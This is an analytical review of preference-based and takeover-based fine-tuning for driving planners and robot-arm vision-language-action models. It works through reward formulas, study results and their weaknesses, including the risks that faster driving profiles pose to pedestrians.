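Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, present TrajHF, a method for matching a planner to different driving styles. Their experiments cover only one style, which they call aggressive.

Labelling scenes by hand was too slow, so the researchers began with takeovers, moments when a human driver took control from the car. They sorted these into six categories, such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative", and used them to find similar situations in recorded driving. A program then marked the frames in which the driver began to change speed or direction, and people checked a random sample. This produced 4,489 clips of aggressive driving, such as using the opposite lane to pass a slower vehicle. The human preference comes from the choice of clips, since no rater compared two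 trajectories to produce the training reward.

The planner turns random noise into a four-second trajectory in ten steps. During fine-tuning, it generates eight trajectories for each scene, and a program compares them with the recorded drive:

reward = −0.5 × average position error − 0.5 × final position error

GRPO then reinforces the trajectories that came closer to the recording than the rest of the group. Training for an aggressive style therefore rewards staying close to what an aggressive driver did. The reward has no term for collisions, road edges or traffic laws, so passing a cyclist 30 cm closer than the recorded driver did is penalized no more than passing 30 cm further away.

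Two other parts of the method are meant to keep the driving sound. One is a filter that rejects unsuitable trajectories when the planner is in use. The other is an imitation term in the training loss:

total loss = reinforcement learning loss + α × imitation loss

The imitation loss grows as the planner becomes less likely to produce the trajectories it produced before fine-tuning. In the main experiment, the loss had a weight α of 0.001, and the average position error on aggressive clips was 1.124 m. Without the loss, the error was 1.130 m, so the loss hardly restrained the planner at that weight.

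To measure style, Li and colleagues picked 199 test clips in which the original planner clearly missed the intended style. Five professional annotators compared the original planner's trajectory with a fine-tuned planner's, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that better fitted the style or called them equal. The table also includes a version of the planner fine-tuned by ordinary imitation of the aggressive clips.

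| Fine-tuning | Error on aggressive clips (m) | Error on normal clips (m) | Variety on aggressive clips | Judged better than or equal to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.491 | 1.042 | 0.360 | – |
| Imitation | 1.252 | 1.232 | 0.392 | 65.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.124 | 0.908 | 0.255 | 75.2% |

Reinforcement learning did better than imitation, but the last column may overstate both because it counts ties as successes. A planner identical to the original would score 100%. The 75.2% means that annotators preferred the original in about a quarter of comparisons. If they called half of the pairs equal, they would have preferred the two planners about equally often. The choice of clips also favoured the fine-tuned versions, since the original had already failed on all of them.

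The position errors are also ambiguous. They are averaged over many trajectories per scene, so they can fall just because the trajectories become less varied. Variety did drop, and the error also fell on normal clips, where nobody had asked for aggressive driving.

Li and colleagues cite a NAVSIM score of 93.95, close to the human drivers' score, as evidence that TrajHF respects safety constraints while driving aggressively. But the score seems to come from the planner without its aggressive fine-tuning, because they trained the planner for that test without Li Auto's ordinary driving data, and the aggressive clips also came from Li Auto. The planner also generated 100 candidates per scene for the filter to choose from. For the aggressive version, Li and colleagues report position errors and style judgements but no collision rate.

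### A driver's profile and the wish of the moment

*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a driver's lasting habits from a passing wish, such as to hurry when late for work. Thirty people filled in a questionnaire about their background and driving, then drove 20 scenarios in the CARLA simulator with a steering wheel and pedals.

One network turns each questionnaire into a list of numbers, the driver's profile. A second network does the same for a stretch of that person's driving. Training makes the two lists similar if they belong to the same driver and dissimilar otherwise, using the loss

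−ln( exp(s_own / τ) / sum over all drivers of exp(s / τ) )

where s is the similarity between a stretch of driving and a profile, and τ sets how much differences in similarity count. Suppose there are three drivers, τ is 0.5, and a stretch has a similarity of 0.8 to its own driver's profile and 0.2 and 0.1 to the others. The network then gives the right driver a probability of 65%, and the loss is 0.44. After this training, the planner needs only a questionnaire to produce a profile for somebody new.

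The planner starts from SimLingo, an existing VLA, and learns small corrections to its speed and steering. GRPO rewards corrections that bring the car closer to what the driver did at that moment. To teach the planner to use driver profiles, Wang and colleagues also pair the same scene with a very different driver's profile and rescale the recorded action to match that profile. If a brisk driver averages 0.6 on the accelerator and a gentle one 0.3, the target for the gentle profile should be half the brisk driver's action. The paper's formula inverts this ratio, which would double the action. This is presumably a misprint, because the trained planner drives more gently for cautious drivers.

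A wish expressed in ordinary language changes a different reward:

reward = w_s × safety + w_e × efficiency + w_c × comfort

Safety is 1 if the time to collision stays above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Efficiency is highest at a preferred speed, and comfort is 1 if steering and acceleration stay within limits. GPT-5 reads the instruction and a description of the scene, then proposes the three weights, the preferred speed and all the thresholds, within bounds for each style. Experts review its proposals.

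An instruction to hurry can therefore change what counts as safe. A car 20 m behind another and closing at 8 m/s would hit it in 2.5 seconds, so it would earn the safety point if the threshold were two seconds but not if it were three.

Changing the weights can also reverse which plan is chosen. Suppose one plan scores 0 for safety but 1 for efficiency and comfort, while another scores 1 for safety and comfort but only 0.5 for efficiency. Wang and colleagues used fixed weights of 0.35 for safety, 0.35 for efficiency and 0.30 for comfort in one version. With those weights, the safe plan scores 0.825 and the unsafe plan 0.65. With illustrative weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for somebody in a hurry, the unsafe plan scores 0.8 and the safe plan 0.7.

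### Recognisable driving, including for new drivers

Wang and colleagues trained the planner on 25 of the 30 drivers and kept five for testing. They grouped all the drivers by their recorded driving and checked whether the planner's driving for each profile fell into that driver's group. For two drivers from the training data, the planner matched the driver's group on 11 of 12 routes each. For two new drivers, it matched on 10 of 12. An earlier method that adjusts only a preference for speed and comfort matched on three routes for one new driver and four for the other.

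Ten evaluators also rated, from 1 to 10, how closely the car's driving resembled each driver's own. The averages were 8.7 and 8.3 for the two familiar drivers and 7.8 and 8.0 for the new ones. The new drivers' scores are good given that the planner had only their questionnaire answers, though placing a driver in the right group is easier than matching an individual. The ratings measure resemblance rather than preference, and participants in Basu and colleagues' study often preferred a ride that did not resemble their own driving.

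To test the style instructions, five evaluators rated driving clips on how well they followed the requested style, how smooth and efficient they were, and how safe they looked. Drive My Way scored higher than SimLingo and another personalised planner. But for all three planners in all four types of scene, two evaluators scored conservative clips highest and aggressive clips lowest, and another two did the reverse, so the evaluators' own taste evidently affected the ratings.

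### Safety under the faster profiles

Wang and colleagues report Bench2Drive's driving score and success rate, which both fall when the car commits infractions. They do not report collision or infraction rates separately, so it is unknown how either changes with style. Unlike the standard test, theirs ended a route at the first collision.

| Planner | Instruction | Driving score | Success rate | Speed (m/s) | Gap to car ahead (m) |
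|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | Conservative | 78.18 | 65.56% | 7.21 | 29.12 |
| SimLingo | Aggressive | 78.56 | 65.83% | 7.66 | 25.99 |
| Drive My Way, fixed weights | Conservative | 81.48 | 71.05% | 7.75 | 26.90 |
| Drive My Way, fixed weights | Aggressive | 82.19 | 70.97% | 7.86 | 26.46 |
| Drive My Way | Conservative | 82.72 | 71.56% | 6.18 | 30.05 |
| Drive My Way | Aggressive | 79.50 | 67.36% | 7.72 | 26.37 |

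In the full version, the success rate was 4.2 percentage points lower with the aggressive instruction than with the conservative one, a difference of about nine of the 220 routes. Some of those routes may have failed for reasons other than a collision. With fixed weights, the instruction hardly changed the driving or the success rate.

The learned profiles show a similar pattern. Of the ten drivers Wang and colleagues list, the four with the fastest profiles have the four lowest driving scores, averaging 93.0 against 96.0 for the other six. One fast driver's profile also lost 11 points in emergency-braking scenes when the instruction was aggressive, but that result comes from only three routes, where a single red-light violation would lower the score by about 10 points. Together, the results suggest that more aggressive driving caused more failures, although Wang and colleagues describe the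 planner as maintaining safety.

### Risks to people outside the car

The averages in the table are enough to show that pedestrians bear the risk of a faster ride. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 6.5 m ahead, and the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². At the conservative average of 6.18 m/s, the car stops about 20 cm short of the pedestrian. At the aggressive average of 7.72 m/s, it hits the pedestrian at 19 km/h. The passenger would probably be unhurt and on most trips would simply arrive earlier, so they could sincerely and consistently prefer the faster ride.

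Measuring a passenger's preference more accurately still leaves out the interests of pedestrians, and of people in the car ahead when the gap is short. The passenger shares the risk of a crash with another vehicle, which may be one reason people in simulators choose longer gaps as passengers than they keep when driving. That self-interest protects pedestrians and cyclists much less.

### Tesla's rolling stops and speed profiles

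Tesla has sold cars with driver-selected settings that raise the same problem. Its engineers programmed these settings rather than learning them from preference labels.

In October 2020, Tesla introduced a "rolling stop" in the test version of its Full Self-Driving software. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a car with the function enabled could pass through a junction with stop signs on every approach at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping. It could do this only if it detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was sufficient, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

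Tesla met the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on 20 January to recall 53,822 cars. A software update disabled the function. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries that the function had caused but accepted that it might increase the risk of a collision. NHTSA (2022) also gave the failure to stop as the safety concern when it acknowledged the recall. The conditions protected only people whom the car detected, whereas a full stop also gives the car and everyone else more time to notice each other.

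A broader recall a year later covered 362,758 Teslas whose software could drive straight on from a turn-only lane, fail to stop completely or break speed limits (Fortune, 2023).

NHTSA responded differently to Mad Max, a later speed profile. Tesla described it as having "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the Hurry profile, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. In a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* (2025), NHTSA said it was seeking more information from Tesla and that the person behind the wheel was "fully responsible" for driving and obeying traffic laws.

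NHTSA had already opened a wider investigation that month into traffic violations by Tesla's software. *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA's December letter to Tesla, lists behavior at red lights and railway crossings, driving on the wrong side of the road, and improper lane use in its definition of the suspected defect. The list does not include speeding or the choice of a speed profile.

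Holding the driver responsible assigns blame after a crash, but it does not make a fast profile safer for pedestrians. It is also harder to do when the car has no driver. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in active school zones, which the agency began reviewing in October 2026. The document lists no crashes and does not link the alleged speeding to a selectable profile.

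### When caution backfires

A very cautious car can also create risks, because its caution no longer protects anyone if the driver loses patience and takes over. Li and colleagues sorted real takeovers into six categories, one of which was "too conservative", but they do not say how often these occurred.

Vasile and colleagues found related evidence on a real motorway. After driving themselves, the 42 employees rode in a car that was driven defensively, with a driver-assistance system doing about three quarters of the driving and a trained driver doing the rest. People who drove much like the car rated its comfort at 2.26 on average, on a scale that went up to 3, while more aggressive drivers rated it at 1.83. Vasile and colleagues suggest that aggressive drivers may reject a car that is far more defensive than they are.

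This is compatible with Basu and colleagues' findings, because the aggressive drivers did not ride in a car that drove like them, which they might have liked even less. The aggressive drivers also gave positive comfort ratings overall, and differences in style had no measurable effect on how safe people felt. Sixteen of the 42 did not choose the car's style as one they would want. Those 16 were particularly unhappy with its choice of lane, sometimes because they wanted it to move left and go faster.

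Evidence that automated cars provoke other drivers is weaker. *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic* reports that aggressive and moderate drivers felt less comfortable following an automated car than a human-driven one, and that aggressive drivers also felt less safe. These findings do not show that the drivers tailgated or overtook dangerously, or that the automated car's caution caused these reactions.

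A brisker car could be safer overall than a cautious one if people override the cautious one often enough. Suppose a cautious car has one crash per million kilometres, a brisker car 1.5 and a human driver three. If drivers take over for half the distance in the cautious car but only a tenth in the brisker one, the overall rates are 2.0 and 1.65, so the brisker car is safer. If they take over for only a tenth of the distance in either car, the cautious car is safer, with a rate of 1.2. None of these studies measured the crash and takeover rates needed for this calculation, and comfort ratings cannot replace them.

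Developers can make a car less frustrating without reducing its safety margins, for example by having it change lanes earlier when there is plenty of room. In Drive My Way, an instruction to hurry could raise the preferred speed up to the legal limit and relax the comfort limits, but no preference could change or override the time-to-collision threshold.

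## Learning from drivers who take over

A driver who brakes or grabs the wheel rejects what the planner was doing and shows an alternative from the same position on the road. This gives the developer a preference label without having to ask for one. Unlike Waymo's raters, who watched a video, the driver was also exposed to the danger. Yang and colleagues warn that preference training may achieve little if the compared trajectories don't differ in ways that matter, and a takeover at least marks a difference that the driver cared about. TrajHF used takeovers only to find clips of a driving style, but other methods learn from the corrections themselves.

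### Where the fault begins

Suppose a car approaches a stopped van at 10 m/s and the planner's trajectory continues without stopping. The driver takes over with 12 m left, brakes at 5 m/s² and stops 2 m short of the van. The simplest preference pair starts at the takeover, with the driver's stop as the preferred trajectory and the planner's trajectory as the rejected one.

This label is correct, but it only teaches the planner to brake hard when the van is 12 m away. If the car had started braking two seconds earlier, 32 m from the van, it could have stopped in the same place with a third of the braking force. The recording instead shows the car keeping its speed for those two seconds and then braking hard, so a planner that imitates it learns to brake late.

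Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, tested how much the starting point matters. They sorted 2,843 takeovers from road tests in Beijing and Guangzhou and rebuilt two kinds in a simulator: a pedestrian or cyclist rushing across the road, and a car cutting in sharply after overtaking. They located the fault at the first moment when another road user did something very unlikely, according to a model trained on the planner's past experience. They then trained the planner in varied simulations built around that moment, using a hand-written reward instead of preference pairs.

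The planner passed 82% of the pedestrian scenes and 81% of the cut-ins, compared with 55% and 58% after training on plain replays of the recordings. Starting the simulations at the takeover itself brought almost no improvement. With a random starting point, the planner passed only about half the scenes and got stuck in 39% of the pedestrian scenes, so attributing a takeover to the wrong moment can make a planner too timid.

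### TakeAD's pairs from a simulated expert

In *TakeAD*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) built preference pairs from takeovers in the CARLA simulator. The expert that takes over is a rule-based program, PDM-Lite, instead of a human driver. It reads the true positions of all road users from the simulator and runs alongside the planner. It takes over for two seconds if it predicts a collision or if its steering differs from the planner's by more than a set threshold. Liu and colleagues discarded the few takeovers in which the expert drove badly.

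The planner selects one of 4,096 fixed trajectories and also outputs throttle, brake and steering values directly. The car averages the throttle and steering from these two outputs, and brakes if either one indicates braking.

Each round of training has three stages:

1. The current planner drives, and the expert's takeovers go into a new dataset.
2. The planner imitates a mixture of its original training data and all takeovers so far. This is a long-standing method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, and it shows the planner how to recover in scenes that its own errors led to.
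3. The planner trains on preference pairs from the latest takeovers only.

In the third stage, the expert's action is the preferred one and the planner's most likely action is the rejected one. Because the program forms the pairs during training, the rejected action changes as the planner does. The loss comes from SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference policy. If P_w is the probability of the expert's action and P_l that of the planner's most likely action, then

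loss = −ln σ(β ln P_w − β ln P_l − γ) + ln σ(−γ)

with β and γ both at 0.1. If the expert brakes, and the planner gives braking a probability of 0.2 and driving on 0.5, the loss is 0.05. Once braking is the most likely action, P_w and P_l are the same number and the loss is zero. Training on that example then stops, even if braking is only slightly ahead.

Liu and colleagues compared the stages on Bench2Drive, apparently after a single round:

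| Training on takeovers | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.82 | 25.35% |
| Imitation only | 63.64 | 29.82% |
| Preference pairs only | 63.44 | 33.18% |
| Imitation, then preference pairs | 65.85 | 34.88% |

Imitation makes the expert's action more likely but does not specifically suppress the planner's bad one. Liu and colleagues give this as the reason that combining imitation with preference learning helps. After four rounds, the driving score reached 71.39 and the success rate 40.83%, with the planner succeeding on about 34 more of the 220 routes than at the start. Its average distance from recorded drives rose from 0.87 m to 0.91 m, so an open-loop test would have shown a slight decline.

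A fifth round brought no further gain. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the underlying planner, which detects traffic lights but does not recognise their colour. It also relies on a hand-written rule that pushes the car forward after it has stood still for 2.5 seconds with no vehicle ahead. Before any takeover training, this rule raised the driving score from 56.28 to 61.82 but lowered the infraction score from 0.77 to 0.67 (1 means no infractions).

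Better planners have since surpassed these results. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started from SimLingo, which scored 84.79 without takeover data. After three rounds, the score reached 89.72 and the success rate 73.73%. The method, TakeVLA, also uses the second before each takeover. The expert has not acted yet, so there is no correct action to copy, but the reason for the coming takeover is known. SimLingo describes its decision in words before it outputs a trajectory, so TakeVLA uses that second to train the description, for example to state that the car should stop immediately to avoid a collision.

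In the first round, this raised the average time to collision from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds. Takeover data without it had raised the average from 7.23 to 7.53 seconds. The result supports placing the fault before the takeover. Gao and colleagues also found that takeovers should make up only part of the training data. The driving score was highest when 20% of the samples came from around takeovers and lowest when all of them did.

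Both studies show what a planner can learn from an expert that sees everything and never loses patience. Human drivers provide less reliable corrections.

### How late human corrections are

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers using driver-assistance systems on real roads. About 60% coincided with a turn, a lane change, or a stop at a light or sign. In many of these cases, the driver presumably took over to do something the system could not, so treating every takeover as a rejection of the system's driving would produce many false labels.

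The analysis excluded these and unclear cases and covered 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the takeover.

This is indirect evidence that drivers took over late, because even a prompt driver needs time to slow the car. But it does show that the most dangerous moment often comes at the start of a recorded correction, and a planner should not learn to reproduce it. Some corrections were also abrupt, with 17% of drivers braking harder than 5 m/s² in a separate set of cases where the car was closing in rapidly.

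### Moving corrections earlier in time

In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a planner on 11,162 takeovers, about four million frames in total, from cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each log runs from 30 seconds before the driver intervened to 30 seconds after. Most takeovers concerned navigation, lane changes or obstacles.

Their method looks for a better trajectory than the recorded one at each moment in the six seconds before a takeover. It considers three kinds of candidate:

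- the planner's own 32 six-second plans, plus three randomly stretched or shrunk versions of each
- the recorded trajectory
- five copies of the recorded trajectory, moved earlier by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 seconds

Moving a correction earlier does not change its shape. In the van example, a shift of two seconds makes the car start braking 32 m from the van, still at 5 m/s², and stop 22 m short of it. The stop is now early but still abrupt, and the car may wait needlessly far back. Moving a swerve earlier can also take the car off the road if the road has a different shape at that point, as happened in two of Ren and colleagues' four examples.

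The method also accepts shifted copies whose starting speed differs from the car's by up to 5 m/s, although no car can lose that much speed in an instant. Ren and colleagues treat the candidates as proposals, and a scoring network chooses among them.

The scorer rates whole trajectories and has two training losses. One rewards it for giving the highest score to the candidate closest to what the car actually did. This loss has full weight in normal driving and after takeovers, but only a tenth of that weight in the six seconds before a takeover. The other loss applies only to those six seconds:

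loss = ln(1 + exp(s_recorded − s_others))

Here s_recorded is the score of the recorded trajectory, and s_others is an average of the alternatives' scores, weighted towards the highest ones. If s_others is 1, the loss is 1.31 when s_recorded is 2 and 0.31 when s_recorded is 0. The scorer therefore learns to rate the driving around a takeover below the alternatives in general. The labels don't identify the best alternative, so the scorer has to learn which one is best from normal driving.

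A candidate replaces the recorded trajectory as the training target only if it scores more than 0.1 higher, which happened in about a third of cases. The planner then learns to imitate the new targets. The finished planner does not include the scorer.

Ren and colleagues tested the planners in 587 scenes reconstructed from other takeovers. A planner succeeded if it produced a valid trajectory and avoided road users, obstacles and kerbs.

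| Training on takeover data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 70.87% |
| Imitating recordings adjusted by a hand-written cost function | 71.89% |
| Imitating the best of the planner's own plans | 73.42% |
| Imitating candidates chosen by rules | 75.13% |
| Imitating the recordings | 75.30% |
| Maximising the scorer's rating directly | 77.34% |
| Full method | 81.60% |

Imitating the raw recordings helped overall, particularly with left turns across oncoming traffic. In scenes where cars cut in, it lowered the success rate from 86.94% to 84.90%, while the full method raised it to 92.65%. That drop is about five scenes, so it is only weak evidence that late corrections do harm.

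Maximising the scorer's rating directly did worse than using the scorer to choose targets. Ren and colleagues suggest that the planner moved away from the trajectories the scorer was trained on, which would be a form of over-optimisation.

They also trained a scorer on preference pairs inspired by TakeAD, in which the recorded trajectory was preferred. The resulting planner succeeded in 76.31% of scenes, compared with 77.16% with no preference signal and 81.39% with the full method. This does not contradict TakeAD's results, because PDM-Lite's corrections are better to imitate than a human's late corrections.

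The evidence that time shifts caused the improvement is less clear. Success rose from 75.93% with three shifted copies to 81.48% with five, which suggests that the shifts of 2 and 2.5 seconds mattered most, but Ren and colleagues report no version without shifts. The number of random variations also had a large effect, since adding two more per plan lowered success to 78.62%.

Ren and colleagues' test also favours early braking. As in NAVSIM, the other road users only replay their recorded movements, and the checks they list do not penalise needless stops, so a planner that had become too cautious could still score well.

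### Carrying a correction forward

A takeover also prevents the planner from reaching the most dangerous positions, so the recording contains no corrections for them. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, supply the missing corrections by predicting where the car would have gone without the takeover. If the planner steers straight towards an obstacle and the driver steers left, the method predicts the car's next few positions under the planner's action. For each predicted position, it adds a preference pair with steering left as the preferred action and steering straight as the rejected one.

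The driver never saw those positions, so the labels are guesses. Steering slightly left may be right now but far too little half a second later. Cai and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, the gap between the planner's performance and the human's is at most of the order of

√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

where ε is the error left after training, δ_pref measures how far the copied labels differ from what the human would really do, and δ_dist measures how far the positions in the pairs differ from those the planner visits. Predicting further ahead reduces δ_dist but increases δ_pref. In their driving simulator, four steps worked best, or about 0.4 seconds.

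After 10,000 training steps with a human supervisor, the planner completed 76% of new test drives, compared with 46% for the best earlier method. The supervisor controlled the car for 2,900 steps instead of 4,900. With a simulated expert, the method succeeded in 81% of drives. Its success rate fell to 42% without the preference pairs and to 4% without imitation of the expert's corrections.

The supervisor also sees the planner's predicted path on the screen and can intervene before the car reaches the danger. This could lead to earlier interventions, though Cai and colleagues did not measure the display's effect on timing. They assume that the human always knows and demonstrates the best action.

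### Impatience, distrust and speeding

Drivers often take over for reasons other than danger. In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024), 17 Porsche employees commuted with a system that controls speed but not steering, and recorded a spoken reason each time they intervened. They intervened 3,335 times, about once every 1.7 minutes, counting changes to the set speed. With each driver weighted equally, 53.7% of interventions reflected personal preference, 27.7% concerned traffic the system was not designed to handle, 12.3% corrected wrong sensor or map data, and 2.3% were accidental.

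Roughly a fifth of all interventions raised the speed on a straight road above the legal limit. A planner that treated every correction as better driving would learn to speed. Drivers also differed, with six of the 17 accounting for over 80% of the cases in which a driver delayed slowing down for a lower limit.

Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance software. Some took over because it ran red lights or steered towards adjacent traffic, and others because they were frustrated, distrustful or in a hurry. Some were embarrassed, had an uncomfortable passenger or wanted to avoid angering other drivers. Takeovers can therefore carry some information about people outside the car, but only as far as the driver notices and cares about them. The interviews do not show how common each reason is.

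The most direct way to separate these cases is to ask drivers why they took over. Schwager and colleagues did this but did not train a system on the answers. Judging the reason afterwards is harder. When members of Wang and Zhou's team relabelled 325 takeovers without seeing the original labels, they agreed on the type of situation in only 79.4% of them.

Zhou and colleagues tested an automatic filter that discards a takeover if no other road user did anything unexpected. It correctly found no cause in 92.5% of 2,400 cases, but these were frames of normal driving used in place of actual casual takeovers. The filter would also discard a takeover prompted by the planner's own mistake if the other road users were behaving normally.

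Ren and colleagues' scorer partly protects against needless takeovers, because it can keep the original target when no alternative scores clearly higher. They did not test it separately on such takeovers.

### Dangers without a takeover

A driver who fails to notice a cyclist will not take over, so a close pass produces no correction to learn from. Nordhoff and De Winter cite earlier research in which some users of Tesla's Autopilot became complacent, stopped paying attention or slept while it was driving. Such drivers are likely to miss dangers, but none of these studies measured how often they do.

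Some methods count missed takeovers as examples of good driving. Ren and colleagues' scorer treats automated driving as good if no takeover follows within six seconds. If the driver doesn't take over because they were looking elsewhere during a close pass, the scorer learns to rate that pass highly.

TakeAD's expert avoids much of this problem because it can take over whenever it predicts a collision, but it relies on knowing every road user's true position. On real roads, developers could search the logs for near-misses in which the driver didn't take over, but they would find only the dangers that the sensors detected.

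Even when a driver is attentive, not intervening is weak evidence of approval, because intervening takes effort and people may tolerate driving they mildly dislike. Of the 17 drivers in Schwager and colleagues' study, 13 said they were satisfied with the system where they had not intervened, three were neutral and one was dissatisfied.

### Fewer takeovers as planners improve

As a planner improves, its developers have fewer takeovers to learn from. Liu and colleagues collected 8,596 samples in TakeAD's first round and about 6,000 in each later round. Zhou and colleagues cite an average of 47,000 km between disengagements for self-driving cars in the United States. At that rate, collecting as many takeovers as Ren and colleagues used would take about 525 million km of driving.

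As the planner improves, the remaining takeovers also become less likely to indicate a real fault. Suppose 60 of every 100 takeovers respond to planner errors and 40 to impatience. If training removes nine tenths of the errors but the drivers don't change, 6 takeovers for errors remain alongside 40 for impatience, and the share caused by errors falls from 60% to 13%. A filter that worked well at first would then have to remove far more false labels for each useful one.

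None of these studies followed human takeovers through successive versions of a planner, so the size of this shift is unknown. TakeAD keeps old takeovers for its imitation stage but uses only the newest ones for its preference pairs. If the takeovers came from human drivers, the newest ones would be the most affected by impatience.

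## Preference training for robot arms

Many robot arms now run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a written instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" into movements of the arm and gripper. OpenVLA, which two of the studies below use, has seven billion parameters and picks each movement from a fixed vocabulary, much as a language model picks words.

To train a VLA, people steer the arm through a task many times and the model learns to imitate them. Because nearly all of these demonstrations succeed, they contain few examples of what to do after a mistake. Suppose the gripper closes just beside the cup. In the demonstrations, a closed gripper at that height always holds a cup and moves to the shelf next, so the VLA may move the empty gripper to the shelf and open it. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted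 Action Preference Optimization* that a VLA trained only on expert demonstrations struggled to recover from failures caused by its own actions.

Dropping a cup does much less harm than crashing a car, so developers can let a robot arm attempt a task repeatedly and train it on the difference between good and bad attempts.

### GRAPE's ranking of the robot's own attempts

*GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) had an OpenVLA policy attempt each task five times and ranked the attempts automatically. A VLM first splits the task into stages, such as grasping a grape, moving it to a bowl and dropping it. Other vision models mark keypoints in the image, such as the centres of the grape, the bowl and any obstacles. For each stage, GPT-4o then writes a short program that computes a cost from the positions of the gripper and the keypoints.

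The costs depend on the objective the developer chooses. For task completion, the cost is the distance between the gripper and its target. For efficiency, it is the number of small steps needed to cover that distance. In the published safety example, the gripper incurs a cost of 1 if it does not approach the grape from above. While it carries the grape, it also incurs a cost for coming within 0.1 units (presumably metres) of an obstacle. This cost rises from 0 at that distance to 0.1 at the obstacle's keypoint. For a single gripper position, the cost of touching the keypoint is therefore a tenth of the cost of not approaching the grape from above. The program also doesn't check the arm's elbow or the object in the gripper, either of which could hit something.

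If C₁, C₂ and C₃ are the costs of the three stages, they combine into

external reward = exp(−C₁) × exp(−C₂) × exp(−C₃)

Zhang and colleagues multiply the stage scores because a bad early stage usually spoils the later ones. But the product equals exp(−(C₁ + C₂ + C₃)), so it ranks attempts exactly as the sum would, and a bad early stage lowers the score no more than an equally bad late one.

The final score of an attempt is

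score = 0.01 × ln(probability of the attempt) + 0.01 × external reward + 2 × success

where the probability is the policy's own and success is 1 or 0. The attempts with the highest and lowest scores form a preference pair. With costs of zero or more, as in the published examples, the external reward lies between 0 and 1 and can change the score by at most 0.01. It should therefore hardly ever affect the ranking. Yet when Zhang and colleagues removed it in simulation, average success fell from 43.1% to 36.8%, so the published weights or formula may differ from what they ran.

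The training loss is DPO applied to whole attempts. For each attempt, it sums ln(P/Q) over the steps, where P is the new policy's probability of the action taken and Q is the reference policy's. It then compares the sums for the better and the worse attempt, as in Tian and Goel's training on recorded traffic. Small changes add up over an attempt. If both attempts last 100 steps, and the new policy makes each action 1% more likely in the better one and 1% less likely in the worse one, the sums differ by 2.0. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.60.

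The loss does not identify which action caused a failure. If the robot grasped the grape well but then dropped it beside the bowl, training makes the good grasp less likely too. With many pairs, good grasps would appear more often in the better attempts, which would correct this. But Zhang and colleagues had only 15 pairs from the real robot, chosen from 75 attempts.

### Success and collisions under different objectives

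Even so few pairs improved the policy's success rate. Zhang and colleagues tested each policy in 300 real trials, ten for each of 30 tasks. Most of the tasks differed from the training data, for example in their objects, backgrounds or wording. The policy trained by imitation succeeded in 32.3% of trials, compared with 39.3% for one trained with DPO on single steps and 50.3% for GRAPE. In simulation, their average success rates were 29.5%, 33.7% and 43.1%. Two more rounds of attempts and training raised GRAPE's simulated average only to 44.9%.

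They also trained separate policies for task completion, efficiency and safety. A collision here means that the robot hit an object.

| Training | Collisions, real | Success, real | Steps, real | Collisions, simulated | Success, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.3% | 34.6% | 142 | 66.5% | 27.5% |
| GRAPE for task completion | 38.6% | 58.5% | 132 | 59.5% | 42.5% |
| GRAPE for efficiency | 58.5% | 51.7% | 126 | 57.5% | 38.5% |
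| GRAPE for safety | 29.8% | 54.3% | 146 | 46.0% | 37.0% |

The safety objective reduced collisions by 44% on the real robot and 31% in simulation. The paper's headline figure of 37.44% is the average of these two. The safety policy still had a collision rate of about 30% on the real robot and completed slightly fewer tasks than the policy trained for completion.

Training for task completion also reduced collisions, presumably because clumsy attempts tend to both hit things and fail. On the real robot, however, the efficiency objective raised both success, from 34.6% to 51.7%, and collisions, from 53.3% to 58.5%. A developer who tracked only success would have missed the increase in collisions.

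### Labels from an operator's interventions

GRAPE's pairs must start from the same situation, which is possible at the beginning of a task but difficult in the middle. Once a cup has fallen over, nobody can restore the scene exactly to try a different grasp. Xia and colleagues therefore label single actions as good or bad instead of using pairs, in a method called human-assisted action preference optimisation (HAPO).

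An operator watches the robot and takes control when it gets into difficulty, much like the drivers in the previous section. HAPO labels the last ten actions before each intervention as bad and everything else as good, including the operator's corrections. For an action with r = ln(P/Q), the training objective assigns

value of a good action = λ_good × σ(r − z)

value of a bad action = λ_bad × σ(z − r)

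where z is the KL divergence between the new policy and the reference policy. Training maximises the average value. Before training, r and z are both zero, so σ is 0.5. If the new policy halves the probability of a bad action and z has risen to 0.1, σ for that action rises to 0.69.

The two λ weights account for how far off a predicted movement is. OpenVLA represents movements as entries in a vocabulary, and in terms of probability, an error of one millimetre counts the same as an error of ten centimetres. HAPO converts the policy's predicted action back into a movement and measures its distance from the recorded one. It gives a good action more weight when the prediction is far from it, and a bad action more weight when the prediction is close to it.

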